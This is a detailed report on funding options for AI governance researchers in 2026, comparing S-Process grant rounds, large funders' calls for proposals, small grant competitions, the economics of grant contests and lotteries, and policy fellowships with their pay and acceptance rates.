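Each donor would prefer the other to pay, and the rule reduces this old problem without removing it entirely. If the donor with $8 million left the project off the list, the smaller donor might cover the full $150,000, and the larger one would have $80,000 more for other things. Zvi Mowshowitz, an evaluator in both systems, accepts in *Introducing Lightcone Commons* (thezvi, 2026) that people can game the process somewhat, but thinks they can't do it without being obvious. This seems plausible while the group is small, because donors and evaluators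 on the platform can see the evaluators' funding orders by default. It may be less true if many new donors join.

*Lightcone Commons*, the launch post, promises "no vetoes or constraints" on recommendations, so no donor can block another's grant. At the end of a round, each donor must approve their own final list, and if one makes a change, the others can respond. Donors then have two months to send the money, and the platform bars anyone who misses this deadline from later rounds.

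Donors pay fees of 5% on top of each grant, with 3% going to the platform and 2% to the evaluators who recommended it. The $150,000 grant above would cost its donors an extra $7,500. In a $45 million round, the evaluators' share at full rates would be $900,000, an average of $60,000 for each of the fifteen people confirmed by 1 November. The real figure is probably lower, since donors who move large amounts pay less. Still, donors might want to bear in mind that an evaluator earns nothing for advising them to hold on to their money.

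### Money before the round ends

Because a round takes months and some applicants need money sooner, the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) gives around 40 people, called Speculators, budgets of roughly $400,000 to $500,000 each. Each can approve a Speculation Grant without asking the others. Manifund puts their combined budget at about $20 million, up from $4 million when the programme began. SFF says most organisations have the money within a month of approval. Applicants use the same form for Speculation Grants and the round.

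The round later subtracts the Speculation Grant from the amount it recommends. The Future Society had received a Speculation Grant of $10,000 in 2025, so it was due another $326,000 from the round. If the round recommends less than the Speculator gave, the recipient keeps the full Speculation Grant. The Secure AI Project, which works on AI policy, kept its Speculation Grant of $520,000 when the round recommended only $383,000.

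The $10,000 Speculation Grant was worth much more to The Future Society than the money itself, because any Speculation Grant guarantees an application a place in the round. SFF requires evaluators to at least skim every application that has one. They may also evaluate others, but SFF says this is rare, and over 95% of the applications evaluated in past rounds had a Speculation Grant. On the 2025 list, 82 of the 88 projects had one.

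Evaluators are unlikely to rescue an application that no Speculator endorsed, because their workload gives them little reason to search for one. SFF expects each evaluator to spend about 30 hours on a round, and Mowshowitz reports that over 200 applications remained in the latest round even after this filter. An evaluator who looked at them all would have about nine minutes for each, with no time left for meetings. Mowshowitz spent more than 30 hours, sometimes several times more, and still felt short of time.

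A researcher without a Speculation Grant will therefore probably not have their application evaluated, and will receive no money in the meantime. Unknown researchers are at a further disadvantage because SFF refills Speculators' budgets when a round settles their grants, which gives Speculators some reason to back projects they expect the evaluators to like. However, an applicant has to convince only one of 40 Speculators, who have more to give than most of the small-grant programmes. Of the roughly 200 applications that got through to evaluation in 2026, about half received a recommendation. SFF has not published the total number of applications, so a newcomer's odds are unknown.

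Lightcone Commons dropped the requirement. Its equivalents of Speculators are direct grantors, who each get a budget from a donor to make immediate grants. If a direct grantor pays a researcher $10,000 in September and the October round allocates $60,000 to the same project, $10,000 goes back to the grantor's budget and the researcher gets the other $50,000. If the round allocates nothing, the grantor bears the loss. Habryka limited direct grants in the first round, but he wants most successful applicants to eventually get some money within one or two weeks of applying.

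Applicants without a direct grant still compete on the same terms as others. A screening team reads every application, but evaluators don't have to, and Mowshowitz plans to skip those outside his main interests. This could help or hurt governance applicants. The evaluators include Lowe Lundin of the Transformative AI Fund and Zach Stein-Perlman, who has tracked AI companies' safety practices. One of them might read a paper on trade law more carefully than twelve hurried generalists would, or the paper might fall outside every evaluator's expertise.

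### Where the money went

| Round | Total | Grants | Average grant |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFF 2025 | $34.3M | 88 | $390,000 |
| SFF 2026 Main Round | $63.1M | 115 | $549,000 |
| Lightcone Commons, first round | about $45M expected | no list by 1 November | unknown |

The SFF totals are recommendations, and the 2026 total is the lower figure SFF gave in October after revising its list. Tallinn is funding $34.1 million of that round, almost exactly what he funded alone in 2025. Moskovitz is funding the other $29.0 million, which accounts for nearly all of the growth.

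The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) has recently given more than it forecast, so a low estimate for a track has been a poor reason not to apply. According to its *SFF Grant & Application Announcements*, the main 2024 round distributed $19.9 million against an estimate of $5–15 million, and the next two rounds also went well over their estimates. The forecast for the freedom track was furthest off. SFF expected it to give $2–4 million in 2026, and it gave $31.2 million.

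JuanGarcia (2025), in *SFF 2025 funding by cause area*, calculated that about 86% of the 2025 money, or $29 million, went to AI. About 28 grants went to organisations that mainly work on AI law, policy, standards or related advocacy. These grants total $12.3 million, or 36% of the round, with a median of about $370,000. Others would classify some organisations differently. The count includes campaigning groups such as Encode but leaves out the AI Futures Project, which publishes forecasts that policymakers read. Including its $2 million would raise the share to 42%.

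Only three of the 88 grants name an individual researcher. They total $690,000, or 2% of the money, and all three researchers do technical alignment work. Each received the money through a charity, as SFF requires. A fourth grant, of $593,000, went to a research programme named after its leader, which doesn't work on governance either. So the 2025 round gave a lot to governance organisations but nothing to anyone who does governance research alone, at least under their own name. Some of the organisations presumably used the money to hire such people.

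Some of the $34.3 million was also conditional. About $9.7 million took the form of matching pledges, which SFF pays only if the recipient raises money elsewhere. Applicants could choose this, and the algorithm favoured those who did. The Centre for the Governance of AI had a recommendation of $756,000, of which $696,000 was a pledge at 25 cents for each outside dollar. To claim all of it, the centre had to raise

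$696,000 / 0.25 = $2.78 million

from others by the end of September 2026. That is feasible for an established institute. It would be hopeless for most people working alone, and none of the three named individuals had a pledge.

An earlier experiment suggests that SFF's rules, more than the S-Process itself, explain why so few individuals receive grants. In the second half of 2023, Tallinn was the largest donor both to an SFF round and to Lightspeed Grants, a separate programme on which Habryka worked. SFF published the results of both in one table. About 50 of the roughly 93 Lightspeed grants are listed under a person's surname, and some were as small as $1,000. The SFF grants went to organisations, university groups and projects backed by a charity. According to SFF, the two programmes had similar applicants but different evaluators.

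Even there, few of the individuals worked on governance. Only about six of the 50 grants have titles that concern law, policy or a moratorium on advanced AI. One was $40,400 for work on AI and pharmaceutical regulation, and another was $54,900 for an assessment of AI, trade and safety. The largest was $404,200 for litigation.

Lightcone Commons should be closer to Lightspeed than to SFF, because it accepts individuals and can provide the fiscal sponsorship itself. Its first round drew more money than Habryka had forecast, including some from the closing Long-Term Future Fund. His forecast in July was $15–25 million, and by November the estimate on its site was about $45 million. It had not yet published a list of grants, but one recipient, Manifold Markets, which runs a prediction market, said the donors had decided to give it $275,000. Outsiders can't tell how much went to governance or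 to individuals until the full list is published.

### The applicant's calendar

| | SFF 2026 Main Round | Lightcone Commons, first round |
|---|---|---|
| Applications close | 22 April | 23 August |
| Last day for a Speculation Grant to count | 6 May | none needed |
| Recommendations | 30 September | due about 23 October |
| Payment | by the end of 2026 | usually within a month of the decision |

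An SFF applicant who met the deadline waited 161 days for the announcement and may wait more than eight months for the money. A Speculation Grant delivers part of the money in a few weeks. Without one, an organisation can draw on its reserves, but a person who has already left a job needs about eight months of savings and may still get nothing.

Applicants who miss the deadline wait much longer. SFF takes applications all year and holds late ones for the next round. If the 2027 round follows the same calendar, someone who applied on 23 April 2026 will hear back in September 2027, 17 months later. A Speculator can fund that person in the meantime.

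Lightcone Commons' first round allowed two months between the deadline and the planned decision, and the platform now says it aims to run a round every month. The second round was due to close in mid-December, with applications due about three weeks earlier. In September, Habryka hoped to reach the monthly pace in early 2027 and to cut the average decision time to two or three weeks. That would be faster than the Long-Term Future Fund usually was, and applicants would hardly notice the rounds.

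It is less certain that evaluators can keep up. When Lightcone Commons was planning four rounds a year, it told them to expect 20 to 30 hours of work per round, or 80 to 120 hours a year. Twelve rounds at the same hours per round would take 240 to 360 hours. The actual total should be lower because each monthly round would bring fewer new applications, but most of the evaluators have other work, as the Long-Term Future Fund's managers did.

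## Calls for proposals from large funders

*Announcing Open Philanthropy's AI governance and policy RFP* (JulianHazell, 2024) opened a call for AI governance research on 17 July 2024. Coefficient Giving took applications from anyone, in any country, until it closed the call on 25 January 2026. It will probably run more governance calls but hasn't decided when, so the old terms are the best guide to what a new one would require.

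### How the governance call worked

Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals* lists six subjects:

- technical AI governance, such as testing what models can do or protecting their weights from theft
- policy development, meaning government policies with enough detail for officials to debate and carry out
- policies for the companies that build the most advanced models, such as incident reporting and outside audits
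- international AI governance
- law, including liability and antitrust
- strategic analysis and threat modelling, such as forecasts of how fast AI will advance and studies of how it could do harm

The work had to matter for catastrophic risk, so a study of bias in hiring software would probably not have qualified.

Applicants started with a short form called an expression of interest (EOI). If grantmakers liked it, they usually asked for a full proposal. If they liked the proposal, one of them investigated the grant. The figures for the last three stages come from Coefficient Giving's *Grantmaking Process*, which covers its grants in general.

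| Stage | Applicant's work | Usual wait |
|---|---|---|
| Expression of interest | up to 1 hour | up to 3 weeks |
| Full proposal | 2–6 hours | up to 3 weeks |
| Investigation | about 20 hours | 1–3 months |
| Conditional approval | usually none | 1–2 weeks |
| Payment to an individual | paperwork | 22 days (median, 2024) |

A successful applicant would spend roughly 23 to 27 hours on the whole process. If every stage took the maximum time in the table, the money would arrive after about five and a half months, not counting time spent writing. Applicants can be nearly sure of funding before then, because over 99.5% of the grants that Coefficient Giving conditionally approved were funded. Universities wait longer for payment, with a median of 50 days in the United States and 76 elsewhere.

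These times may be out of date. In September 2026, Coefficient Giving said it had shortened its investigations and that a typical grant now needs approval from only one person besides the investigator. It took 12 days from the first conversation to approve $10 million for an institute that encourages mathematicians to work on AI safety.

At the expression of interest stage, grantmakers mainly considered whether the plan could plausibly reduce catastrophic risk, what the applicant had done before, and how good their strategic judgement seemed. Later they also considered what could go wrong, whether the budget was reasonable, and how large the grant should be. They didn't set a number of grants in advance and planned to fund everything above their bar. Most applicants rejected at the first stage got no feedback. Applicants could let Coefficient Giving share their materials with more than 20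 other donors.

Coefficient Giving raised its bar within three months. On 16 October 2024, it wrote that applications had overwhelmed its staff and that it would now reject some proposals it would previously have taken further. The effect on borderline applicants was the same as when the Long-Term Future Fund raised its bar because it was short of money.

### Why the terms suited institutions

Independent researchers could apply, but Coefficient Giving generally preferred projects based at an established institution, such as a think tank or academic lab, or run in close collaboration with one. The institution could help with planning and with getting the results to the right people. Coefficient Giving also wanted a project leader with a record of good research. People without such a record could still apply if their project was unusually well defined, ideally with named advisers.

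The usual size of a first grant, $200,000 to $2 million a year for one or two years, was a bigger obstacle. Grants that large make sense for a funder with so few grantmakers. Coefficient Giving thought other funders should ideally pay for anything smaller, though people could still apply if those funders had rejected them. One person working full-time at the professional rate the Long-Term Future Fund once paid, about $140,000 a year, would not have reached the minimum.

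Setting up an institute was not an easy way around this, because the call mostly excluded new organisations with several aims. General support went to existing organisations with a good record, which had to meet a higher standard. People who wanted money for study or a career change had to apply to a separate programme, now run by BlueDot. A lone researcher's most realistic option was probably to find a think tank that would host the project and include it in a larger budget.

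### Why the call closed

Coefficient Giving closed its governance call for proposals to free up staff time for finding projects itself. According to *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, it makes some grants in response to applications, renews others, and creates some grantees by identifying a gap, recruiting a founder and helping them start. It has moved towards creating grantees because it had received no good applications for many of the gaps it considers critical, such as a credible scorecard for AI companies. Recruiting founders takes far more staff time per dollar than answering applications.

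The blogger Scott Alexander objected in the comments. He said he could name five organisations that could each make good use of another $10 million, and pointed out that the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) has part-time evaluators give away millions after a month or two of work. He argued that if this works, Coefficient Giving should be able to do it too, and if it doesn't, SFF should stop. The post's author declined to discuss particular organisations, but gave general reasons why one that Coefficient Giving rates highly might still be short of money. It may want to depend less on Coefficient Giving, its plans for more money may not meet Coefficient Giving's bar, or it may be waiting for a review. The author also expected the new grantmakers to spend most of their time on strategy and finding founders, which SFF doesn't attempt.

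It is too early to know whether the founders that Coefficient Giving recruits will achieve more than the applicants it would otherwise have funded. The disadvantage for applicants is clearer, because a governance researcher with a good idea and no contacts used to be able to get a grantmaker to read a one-hour form and now depends on a grantmaker noticing them.

### What Coefficient Giving has open now

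According to *Apply for Funding*, Coefficient Giving accepts unsolicited proposals but rarely funds them and may not reply. Two of the funder's open calls could suit someone in AI governance.

Coefficient Giving's *Funding for work that builds capacity to address risks from transformative AI* supports "capacity-building", which means bringing people into the field, helping those already in it, and informing public debate. Individuals and organisations can apply for funding for full-time or part-time projects. Applications are always open, and most applicants can expect a decision within three months. The average grant is around $300,000, according to UC Santa Cruz's *Open call* (2026), but sizes vary widely.

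This call is mainly for projects other than research, although the boundary is loose. Its examples include a retreat for law students, a workshop on governing very rapid economic growth driven by AI, and a book about what the world might look like before and after advanced AI arrives. Someone who wants to write about liability law would have a better chance proposing a course or a publication for a wider audience than a journal article.

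The other call is Project Tailwind, for people who want to found an organisation. Coefficient Giving's *Project Tailwind* describes it as one part of a wider search that includes talent scouts, pitch days and a bounty for referring successful founders. The grants come in three sizes:

| Stage | Amount | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-seed | $200,000–$2 million | 9–18 months |
| Seed | $2–20 million | 18–36 months |
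| Scale | $20 million to over $200 million | not fixed |

According to Coefficient Giving's *Frequently Asked Questions*, individuals can get pre-seed money before setting up a legal entity and can pay themselves a competitive salary. The smallest pre-seed grant would support one person at $140,000 a year for about 17 months. In that respect, Tailwind is more generous to people without an employer than the governance call was.

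But it is for people who intend to build something, and Coefficient Giving describes its scope as technical safety, security and fieldbuilding. A lawyer who wants to start an organisation that audits AI companies might fit, since auditing experience is one of the strengths the funder is looking for. Coefficient Giving doesn't promise to answer every submission, and it automatically filters out those its software identifies as AI-written.

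### Other calls a governance researcher could enter

Only two of the 13 funders in Manifund's bulletin, Coefficient Giving and SFF, had any call open on 1 November 2026. SFF's was a prize of $5–20 million for starting safety inspections between leading AI companies, which hardly anyone could win alone. The other options are mostly smaller competitions and calls that open for a few weeks or months.

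ACX Grants, which Alexander runs through his blog, is one of the easiest calls to enter without an employer. His *ACX Grants Results 2025* (2025) reports 654 applications and 42 grants, a success rate of 6.4%. The grants he lists range from $5,000 to $150,000, for work as varied as asteroid detection and famine relief. Two are clearly for AI governance. Good Ancestors Australia, which works with members of parliament on AI policy, got $65,000, and a researcher at the Center for Future Generations got $30,000 to help explain scenarios about advanced AI to EU policymakers. Both recipients already had an organisation behind them. Alexander said he had turned down many great ideas, sometimes for lack of money and sometimes because he couldn't evaluate them in enough depth. He expected the next round to begin in late 2026 or early 2027.

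The odds were similar at grantmaking.ai, a new project housed at Manifund. Its first round gave $1 million to 33 of 581 applicants (5.7%), an average of $30,303 each. Reviewers endorsed 91 applications, so at least 58 were rejected despite an endorsement.

Humanity AI's $10 million call is the main public-interest option. It covers education, labour and the economy, and the arts and humanities. Its limits on grant size allow for 10 to 133 grants. The affected community must lead the work, so a governance researcher would probably do best as the partner of a group such as a trade union that wants a say in how employers use AI.

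Applicants to the British AI Security Institute's Challenge Fund hear back about their expression of interest in two to four weeks. Shortlisted applicants spend about two weeks improving the full application with one of the institute's researchers, then receive a decision within four more weeks. In exceptional cases, the institute will make one payment in advance.

The Astralis Foundation's call on middle powers, which closed in October, was closest in subject to the old governance call. It invited applications from individual researchers and writers as well as people who build organisations, and the first form took less than an hour to fill in.

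| Call | Possible without an employer? | Grant size | Success rate | Time to decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *ACX Grants Results 2025* | Yes | $5,000–$150,000 | 6.4% | no figure |
| Humanity AI | Only through a charity | $75,000–$1 million | no figure | no figure |
| AI Security Institute, Challenge Fund | No | £50,000–£200,000 | no figure | 8–10 weeks |
| Astralis Foundation, middle powers | Probably | mostly $100,000–$2 million | no figure | up to 8 weeks |

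Technical calls give a rough idea of the success rates missing for governance calls. The AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports that the Alignment Project received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions. The institute shortlisted 101 and funded 60, at most 7.5% of applications. The Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* reports that an industry-backed fund chose 11 projects from over 100 proposals. Governance calls may well attract fewer applicants, but both rates are well below the 19% that the Long-Term Future Fund accepted even when it was short of money.

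### What the competition costs

When a funder rejects more than nine in ten applicants, most of the hours spent on applications lead to no grant. The grantmaking.ai round gave out $1 million, or $1,721 per application. If applicants' time is worth $70 an hour (about $140,000 a year), 25 hours on each application would be worth about as much as all the grants combined.

Gross and Bergstrom (2018), in *Contest models highlight inherent inefficiencies of scientific funding competitions*, argue that competition pushes applicants in that direction. They cite a survey in which academics at leading American universities spent 19% of their research time on grant proposals. In their model, each applicant has an idea of value v and chooses how strong a proposal to write. In the baseline example, a proposal of strength x costs

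x²/v

in research that the applicant could have done instead, so it is cheaper to write a strong proposal about a good idea. Applicants recover a third of this cost because writing sharpens their thinking. The other two thirds are waste.

Suppose that reviewers judge perfectly, and that the weakest idea to win a grant has value v\*. The winning proposals must be strong enough that people with worse ideas don't find it worthwhile to match them. This requires a proposal so costly that the person at v\* only breaks even, wasting exactly as much as the grant is worth. A winner with a better idea writes a proposal of the same strength at a lower cost, and wastes

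(v\*)²/v

In the baseline example, values run from 0.25 to 1 and poor ideas are more common than good ones. Putting those values into the formulas gives these results:

| Share funded | Weakest idea funded | Average value per grant | Average waste per grant | Waste ÷ value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45% | 0.50 | 0.66 | 0.38 | 58% |
| 15% | 0.71 | 0.81 | 0.63 | 78% |
| 5% | 0.83 | 0.89 | 0.78 | 88% |

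As the funder becomes more selective, the winning ideas get better, but the waste grows faster, so the net gain per grant falls from 0.28 to 0.11. If the funder supported only the best idea, the waste would almost equal that idea's value.

Gross and Bergstrom didn't base their parameters on data, so these percentages aren't estimates for any real funder. The "share funded" is a share of everyone who could apply, because under perfect review people who know they will lose don't apply. Real reviewers make mistakes, which reduces the waste at low success rates because applicants gain less from polishing an excellent proposal if reviewers can't tell it from a very good one.

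Waste rises further if winning brings the applicant a private benefit, such as promotion, because everyone works harder on their applications and the same people win. Adding a private benefit of 0.25 to the example raises the waste to 105% of the value when 15% of applicants win and 114% when 5% do, so the programme does research more harm than good. Someone who needs the grant to pay rent has a stronger reason to put too much work into the application, and fewer hours to spare, than a salaried academic who might be competing for prestige.

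### Shorter forms, lotteries and prizes

A short first stage is the most common remedy. Suppose that 20 people apply for each $200,000 grant. If each spent 27 hours applying, their time would be worth $37,800 in total, or 19% of the grant. If 19 of them stopped after a one-hour form, the total would be $3,220, or less than 2%.

Applicants may, however, spend more than an hour. Gross and Bergstrom describe two failed attempts to save applicants' time. In 2012, two divisions of the US National Science Foundation introduced a short preliminary proposal, but the total workload hardly changed and they later dropped it. In 2014, Australia's medical research council halved the length of its application form, and researchers spent more time on it than before. Both results fit the model, in which effort depends on what the grant is worth and how many there are, not on the length of the form.

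Coefficient Giving's governance call may have avoided some of this because it set a bar for funding and didn't fix the number of grants. Applicants who only have to clear a bar gain nothing by outdoing each other. The protection was only partial, because the bar rose when too many people applied.

AI writing tools could reduce the time applicants waste on proposals, but also make proposals less useful for screening. Proposals help reviewers screen only if weak ideas are harder to write up well than strong ones, and language models probably reduce that difference.

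In a partial lottery, the funder picks out all the proposals that are good enough and draws the winners at random. Applicants put in less effort because qualifying earns them only a chance of a grant. Grantmaking.ai, for example, could have drawn 33 winners from the 91 proposals that reviewers endorsed. In Gross and Bergstrom's model, if 45% of applicants qualify and 5% win, each qualifier has a one-in-nine chance and puts in a ninth of the effort they would if every qualifier got a grant. There are nine qualifiers per grant, so the waste per grant is 0.38, the same as if the funder had given grants to all 45%. The average winning idea is worth 0.66, compared with 0.89 when the funder picks the top 5%, but the net gain is 0.28 instead of 0.11.

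Several public and private funders already use randomized selection, including the British Academy and the Volkswagen Foundation, according to *A Principled Approach to Randomized Selection under Uncertainty* (2025). *The Costs of Competition in Distributing Scarce Research Funds* (2024) cites results in which the British Academy reported greater diversity among its award holders and their institutions after the first year. *Smooth Partial Lotteries for Stable Randomized Selection* (2026) cites a German study that linked a lottery held before peer review to greater representation of women and lower estimated costs. Neither finding is about the quality of the research.

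A lottery can reject a clearly better proposal and fund a worse one. Funders could reduce this problem by giving stronger proposals more chances in the draw, though this would add some waste. Gross and Bergstrom accept that lotteries may be politically impossible and could put off people who see them as riskier.

A lottery is a much worse choice if a few proposals are worth far more than the rest. In the baseline example, the best idea is only four times as valuable as the worst. If instead one idea in a hundred is worth at least ten times the minimum (a Pareto distribution with exponent 2), the same formulas give a waste of one third of the value under perfect review, however few people win. Funding the top 5% then produces three times as much net gain per grant as a lottery among the top 45%. The Long-Term Future Fund's managers expected most of their impact to come from a few great successes,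 so they would presumably have preferred selecting proposals to running a lottery. But they would have needed to recognise those successes in advance, and they trusted their own scores only near the threshold.

Gross and Bergstrom also suggest sending staff to scout for promising people, much as Coefficient Giving now does, or rewarding finished research. Scouting takes no work from unsuccessful candidates, but it can favour well-known people and create new barriers for historically excluded groups. With prizes for finished work, researchers put their effort into research instead of proposals. A small fund for technical alignment research had paid $75,000 in such prizes by the end of September 2026, according to Manifund. A governance researcher could compete for a prize like that only if they could afford to do the work first.

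## Fellowships and part-time programmes

People with no employer and few publications would struggle to get funding through most of the calls above. Fellowships suit them better because the programmes pay them while they work and expect many of them to be new to the field.

### What a fellow gets besides money

GovAI runs three-month fellowships in London and Washington. According to GovAI's *UK Winter Fellowship 2027, Research Track*, a London fellow gets a supervisor, a desk, weekday lunches, help with travel, and seminars and Q&A sessions with people who work in the field. Fellows spend the first two weeks exploring the subject, then choose a project with their supervisor. Research managers help them decide what to produce, such as a journal article, a report or an opinion piece. Other fellows comment on work in progress.

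Programmes differ a lot in how much freedom fellows have to choose their work. GovAI's fellows choose their own topic. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), an American think tank, usually puts fellows on a supervisor's existing project and accepts only a few independent proposals in each cohort. The Horizon Fellowship places people in federal agencies, Congress and Washington think tanks, and the host directs all their work. Someone who already has a research idea would do better at GovAI or at ERA, a fellowship in Cambridge, England, where fellows develop their own project with a mentor.

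MATS, a fellowship for AI safety research that is mostly technical but has policy tracks, asked its alumni in a 2025 survey how the programme had helped them. Of the 123 people who answered, 32 named better research or technical skills, 30 a stronger CV, 24 professional contacts and 21 a reference from their mentor. Skills came first, but CVs, contacts and references, which mainly help people get hired or funded, got 75 mentions in total. The people who answered had probably done better than those who didn't. Governance fellows might also rank the benefits differently, and contacts may matter more to them because much policy work depends on knowing what officials need.

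A good reference can lead to grants as well as jobs. For instance, a Speculator at the Survival and Flourishing Fund is easier to convince if the applicant has a finished paper and a supervisor the Speculator knows.

### From application to offer

GovAI selects its fellows in three rounds. Applicants send a written application, and those who pass a first check take an automated abstract reasoning test of about 20 minutes. GovAI then pays the remaining candidates to do a work test from home. In the last round, it interviews the finalists online and contacts their referees. For the fellowship that begins on 18 January 2027, applications closed on 12 July 2026 and decisions were due in October. Applicants therefore had to apply six months ahead, and successful ones had about three months to give notice at work.

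Other programmes use the same tools in a different order. IAPS's *AI Policy Fellowship Spring 2027* sets a written task and a short recorded interview before the live interview. According to ERA's *About the Fellowship*, applicants spend about two hours on essay questions, and ERA interviews roughly the top 20%. It then holds a shorter second interview with the candidates it likes most. ERA makes offers as soon as it finds suitable people, so those who wait for the deadline may compete for fewer places. Talos Network, which trains people for AI policy work in Europe, may add an interview with the think tank that would host the fellow.

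The competition is severe. GovAI's *Entrepreneur-in-Residence*, an advertisement for a post for founders, mentions that the fellowships attract nearly 20,000 applications a year and take just over 100 people. This is an acceptance rate of

100 / 20,000 = 0.5%

compared with 6.4% at ACX Grants and 19% at the Long-Term Future Fund when it was short of money. MATS made about 120 offers to roughly 2,200 applicants for its summer 2026 programme, or 5.5%.

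The 0.5% is a share of applications, and one person may apply to both cities and again the next season. If everyone applied four times a year, 5,000 people would be competing for 100 places, and each would have a 2% chance. An individual's chance is probably between 0.5% and 2%. IAPS took 28 fellows in 2026 and plans to take up to 45 in spring 2027, but estimates of how many people apply vary too widely to give an acceptance rate.

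The automated test is needed because of the number of applications. Spending ten minutes on each of GovAI's applications would take one reader 3,333 hours, or about two years of full-time work. MATS went further and used language models to reject the applicants who clearly fell short and to grade the rest against set criteria, before about 600 people went on to the mentors.

Applicants spend more time on selection than the programmes do. If GovAI's form took two hours, as ERA's does, applicants would spend 40,000 hours a year on the first round alone, or 400 hours for every place. A fellow who works 40 hours a week for 12 weeks works 480 hours in total. Applicants might therefore spend nearly as much time applying as fellows spend on research, although many applications surely take much less than two hours, especially if a language model wrote them.

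With odds this low, a rejection is weak evidence that someone couldn't do the work. GovAI can probably recognise the few strongest candidates and the many weak ones, but it must turn down a lot of people who would have been good fellows.

### Terms and pay

The table shows the latest terms. The Washington figures come from GovAI's *DC Winter Fellowship 2027*, the details of the one-year post from GovAI's *Research Scholar*, and Horizon's pay from Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* (2026).

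| Programme | Length | Pay | Per month | Place | Visa help | Places |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GovAI, London | 3 months | £12,000 | £4,000 | London | Yes | over 100 a year, with Washington |
| GovAI, Washington | 3 months | $21,000 | $7,000 | Washington | No | about 20 per cohort |
| GovAI Research Scholar | 1 year | £75,000–£95,000 or $100,000–$150,000 | £6,250–£7,917 or $8,333–$12,500 | London or Washington preferred | UK yes, US rarely | 11 new in 2025 |
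| IAPS | 3 months | $18,000 or $24,000 (senior), plus $3,000 in its two office cities | $6,000–$9,000 | Washington, London or remote | No work visas | up to 45 |
| ERA | 10 weeks | £10,000 | about £4,300 | Cambridge | Yes | no figure |
| Talos | 8-week course, 1 week in Brussels, then 4–6 months for some | €2,000 a month in placements (2024) | €2,000 | Online, Brussels and host | Prefers EU citizens | about 50 a year |
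| Horizon | 6 months (junior) or 1 year | $78,000, $130,000 or over $190,000 a year | $6,500, $10,833 or over $15,833 | Washington | Needs right to work in US | no figure |

The British fellowships pay £1,000 a week. GovAI's London stipend works out to this rate over its three months (12 weeks), and ERA's fellows get the same. The Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) also offers £1,000 a week for a ten-week winter fellowship in Cambridge, plus £7,000 for anyone who has to move there.

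ERA used to pay less but housed its fellows. Opportunity Desk (2025) lists pay for the eight-week winter 2026 programme at a rate of £34,125 a year, or about £656 a week, with free accommodation. The 2027 terms list no accommodation, so a fellow who rents a room in Cambridge for £344 a week is no better off than before.

GovAI's Research Scholars are a good comparison for salaried pay because they do similar work with similar supervision. A London fellow earns about two thirds of what the lowest-paid London scholar normally gets. The gap is smaller in Washington, where the fellowship pays $7,000 a month and the scholar post starts at $8,333. IAPS pays fellows in its Washington office at the same rate as the GovAI fellowship, $21,000 for three months. GovAI's scholars also get a 10% employer pension contribution and 33 days of paid holiday on top of their salary.

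Stipends have been rising. According to Rutgers University, IAPS paid $15,000 or $22,000 in summer 2026, which is $5,000 or $7,333 a month. The spring 2027 rates are 20% higher for ordinary fellows and 9% higher for senior ones. GovAI raised its London stipend from £11,000 in summer 2025 to £12,000 in summer 2026 and has kept it there. Horizon's main rate rose from $113,000 to $130,000 in a year, according to *2026 Horizon Fellowship*.

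The nonprofit research fellowships all pay much less than an AI company does. Anthropic's fellowship pays $3,850 a week for four months, or about $16,700 a month, according to a University of Chicago advertisement to its graduate students. It is mostly for technical work, but one of its five tracks covers economics, society and policy, according to Built In's *This Anthropic Fellowship Offers $3,850 a Week*. A governance researcher who joined would earn more than twice as much as at GovAI in Washington. They would also have Anthropic employees as mentors, so the research would not be independent in either of the senses used here.

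The Research Scholar post is the only one in the table that pays a professional salary for a full year and lets the holder choose the topic. GovAI took only 11 new scholars in 2025. The contract is not renewable, but scholars can apply for a longer job, and GovAI gave three former scholars more permanent posts that year.

### The months between fellowships

A three-month stipend often has to last longer than three months. Someone who did ERA's winter fellowship, which ends on 26 March 2027, and then GovAI's summer fellowship in London, which starts on 7 June, would go ten weeks without pay. The two stipends total £22,000, or about £3,000 a month from 18 January to 27 August. They would also have to apply to GovAI by 22 November 2026, eight weeks before starting at ERA, so their application could not include any research from that fellowship.

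More than half of the last IAPS cohort extended their fellowships by 4 to 12 weeks. ERA offers its top fellows funded full-time positions of six months or more. Both programmes also give some fellows extra money for a career transition. But fellows find out about most of this support only after they start, so someone deciding whether to resign from a job can't count on it.

Students have less to lose by taking a short fellowship. Ten of the 18 ordinary fellows in IAPS's *2026 AI Policy Fellows* were students, from undergraduates to doctoral candidates. The fellowship ran from June to August, when most of the students would have had a long break anyway. The cohort also had ten senior fellows, including a retired army officer and a former diplomat at UNESCO. People in the middle of a career, with a permanent job and no sabbatical, seem to find a three-month fellowship hardest to fit in. GovAI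 says it can sometimes adjust its terms for exceptional senior candidates.

A doctoral award can support someone for years, which avoids gaps in funding. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with extreme risks from technology, offered one for PhD students working on US-China AI governance. The last deadline was in November 2025. According to its *Fellowships* page, the institute has paused all its fellowships while it reconsiders them and has given no date for their return.

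### Programmes that fit around a job

GovAI's US AI Policy Program is for people who already work on policy in American government and think tanks. It takes five hours a week for 12 weeks, three for reading and two for sessions after work. It is free and unpaid, though those who attend in person get dinner. Sixty hours is enough to learn the main debates but leaves no time for a research project, so the programme is more useful to an official who will soon have to deal with AI than to someone who wants to become a researcher.

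SPAR and the Future Impact Group are closer to research. Both let people work part-time and remotely on a project with an experienced researcher, and neither replaces a salary. Future Impact's *Meet our project leads!* includes Séb Krier, who works on policy at Google DeepMind and previously headed regulation at the British government's Office for Artificial Intelligence. Participants gain a piece of work and a contact, which they can use in a fellowship application. One of the 2026 senior IAPS fellows, for example, had done research at both the Future Impact Group and MATS.

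Some full-time fellowships make exceptions for people with jobs. GovAI may offer a part-time place in Washington, at proportionally lower pay, to think tank researchers, government staff and other professionals there who do relevant work. IAPS does the same for a few exceptional candidates. A half-time IAPS fellow would get $3,000 a month for three months. If their employer let them work half-time for half pay during that period, they would lose no pre-tax income if their normal salary was $72,000 or less. A lawyer on $150,000 would be $3,250 a month worse off, which many could afford for three months.

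The first part of the Talos fellowship can also be done alongside a job. It consists of eight weeks of online reading and discussion and one week in Brussels, which an employee can take as holiday. Fellows need to leave their jobs only for the placement. In 2026 Talos added a programme for people with at least ten years' experience. Its training runs alongside a full-time job, and *AI Policy Leaders Programme* lists pay of €5,000 a month, presumably for the placements.

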